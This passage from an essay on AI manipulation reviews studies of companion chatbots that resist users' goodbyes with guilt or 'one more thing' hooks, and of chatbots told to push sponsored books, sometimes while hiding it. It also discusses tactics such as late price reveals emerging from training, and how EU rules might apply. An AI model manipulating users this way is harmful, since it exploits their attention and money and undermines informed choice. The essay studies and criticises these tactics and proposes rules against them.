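De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, which must refer to messages, since the longest average stay was about six times that of the control group. The multiple is also large because people hardly ever answer an ordinary farewell. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer, and some of the messages they sent in that time only asked what the "one more thing" the chatbot had mentioned was.

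Curiosity and anger explained some of the increases, but enjoyment explained none of them. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the companion.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues varied whether people chatted for 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. The hint about one more thing worked equally well after both, so this tactic doesn't seem to depend on rapport or on a history of small agreements. We can't conclude much from this about companions that people have talked to for months, because guilt might work much better on those people than on new users.

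The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, also caused the least resentment. When other people saw these replies in an imaginary app, they rated every one as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hint didn't make them more inclined to stop using the app or to think the company deserved a lawsuit, but the replies about suffering and restraint did both. A company that relied on complaints would probably remove those replies and keep the hint, which holds people in the conversation longest.

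### A chatbot with something to sell

Researchers can use sponsored recommendations to test whether disclosure makes an influence acceptable. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. People used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Of the books it showed, the software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored.

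| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average score, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero. Chatting by itself made little difference, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did about as well as the search page. The instruction to persuade accounts for most of the increase.

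Salvi and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship with labels made no significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so labels may help somewhat. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers ran the labeled version about three weeks after the unlabeled one. Even so, more than half of the people who saw a warning and labels chose a sponsored book, so disclosure clearly didn't bring the rate down close to 22%.

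The labels disclosed who was paying, but not how the chatbot was persuading people. The chatbot described sponsored books at greater length and more often added warnings about the others. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, those warnings can't have reflected a general difference in quality. Readers who trusted them formed an unfairly low opinion of the other books, the kind of faulty belief Noggle describes. Conversations with more of these one-sided warnings also ended more often in a sponsored choice, although nobody varied the warnings separately.

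The version that hid its purpose persuaded fewer people because the chatbot toned down its methods to avoid being noticed, but this version still beat the search page by 18 points. These results fit Klenk's account better than the hidden-influence one, because the most effective chatbot wasn't the most hidden, and making its purpose public didn't make it much more focused on giving readers good reasons.

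Whether people kept the book they chose gives some indication of whether they were worse off. They could keep it or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced real conviction. That may be right, but these rates also include people who resisted and picked an unsponsored book.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasive versions and 1 point in the search version. The drop in the persuasive versions was roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Most people stood by their choice, which suggests a large process harm and a small outcome harm, at least for a popular book that cost them nothing. The outcome harm could be different for an insurance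 policy.

Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond labels, for example by keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals, having outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, or restricting the methods it may use. The participants had not agreed to anything beforehand, so the experiment provides no evidence about escalation. But it is a reason to doubt that a notice such as "this assistant may offer paid services" would protect users much from a sequence of requests.

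### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

The persuasive bookseller's purpose is clear because it had explicit instructions, but often an assistant has no such instructions. Suppose a company trains an assistant partly on whether users subscribe. If more users subscribe when the price happens to come up late in the conversation, training will make the assistant mention the price late more often, which is a low-ball that nobody planned.

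There are good reasons to require intent. Manipulation is normally something one agent does to another, and a rainstorm that drives people into a shop doesn't manipulate them. Klenk's definition begins with an aim. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) counts Noggle's approach among such accounts, and Noggle's 1996 version depends on what the influencer considers a faulty belief or emotion. It is unclear whether an assistant considers anything faulty in the relevant sense. If effects were enough, a tutor whose honest explanation accidentally misled a student would be a manipulator.

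People often manipulate without a conscious plan. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want something from someone and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, without consciously intending to. Small children can be manipulative too. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation, because the way it influences people may not match what they consider good influence, even if its developers mean no harm.

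The user is also in the same position whether or not a manager thought of the tactic. She believed the plan was free when she agreed to it, and she now pays $15 a month. Requiring intent would even give companies a reason to let tactics emerge from training and avoid looking at the results.

Separating whether a pattern is manipulative from who is to blame for it resolves part of this dispute. In the subscription example, the company chose to reward subscriptions, so training favored giving the price late because it worked, whether or not it helped anyone decide. That is very close to Klenk's indifference, so the late price should count as manipulative even if nobody intended it. How much blame the company deserves depends on what it knew and what it tried to find out. If it saw the pattern in its logs and left it in place, it can no longer call the pattern an accident.

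Companion apps may manipulate users without the companies intending it. De Freitas and colleagues show that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye are common after only four exchanges, but they don't show whether the companies wanted them. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters, and some may have asked for a clingy one. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce pleas to stay without any instruction to keep people on the app.

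### Would existing rules cover gradual escalation?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that covered "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of distorting people's behavior. The technique also had to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The adopted Act keeps these elements. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

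Gradual escalation could meet this definition, for example if an assistant led a user with gambling debts from a budgeting tool to a small advance and then to a series of expensive loans. But the harm requirement would almost certainly exclude the running app, since $15 a month is not a significant harm to most people. It is also debatable whether "purposefully" covers tactics that arose in training, even though the ban covers effects as well as objectives.

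The condition about decisions people would not otherwise have made requires the same comparison as an experiment on sequential compliance, and a single conversation cannot show whether it is met. In the invented results for the budget trial, 59% of people uploaded a bank statement after graded requests, compared with 51% of those who heard only the explanations. If the requests put nobody off, about 8 of every 59 uploads were due to the sequence. A regulator could show that the sequence influenced some users, but no user who uploaded a statement could prove that it influenced her.

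The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues, so it has a similar gap for small harms. Suppose that revealing the price late leads an extra 20,000 people to pay $15 a month for a year. Each person loses $180, and together they lose $3.6 million. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A definition based on process would cover revealing the price late, whatever the size of the loss.

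Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in their model cards or in their specifications for how their models should behave.

Whether a behavior document covers escalation depends on its wording. A list of forbidden cues would miss polite escalation, as a count of cues does. A general ban on undermining people's reasoning would cover it but would be hard to apply, because experts and laypeople agree so little about manipulation.

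Narrower rules would be easier to apply:

- Tell the user the full cost, and where the plan leads, before asking for the first commitment.
- If a new cost appears later, ask again as though she had not yet agreed.
- Mention an earlier answer only when it bears on the new request.
- After a clear no, ask again only if something relevant has changed.
- When the user says goodbye, let her go.

These rules would allow the tutor, the therapist and the visa form, but would rule out most of the running app's sequence. An evaluator could usually check them against a transcript without first defining manipulation.
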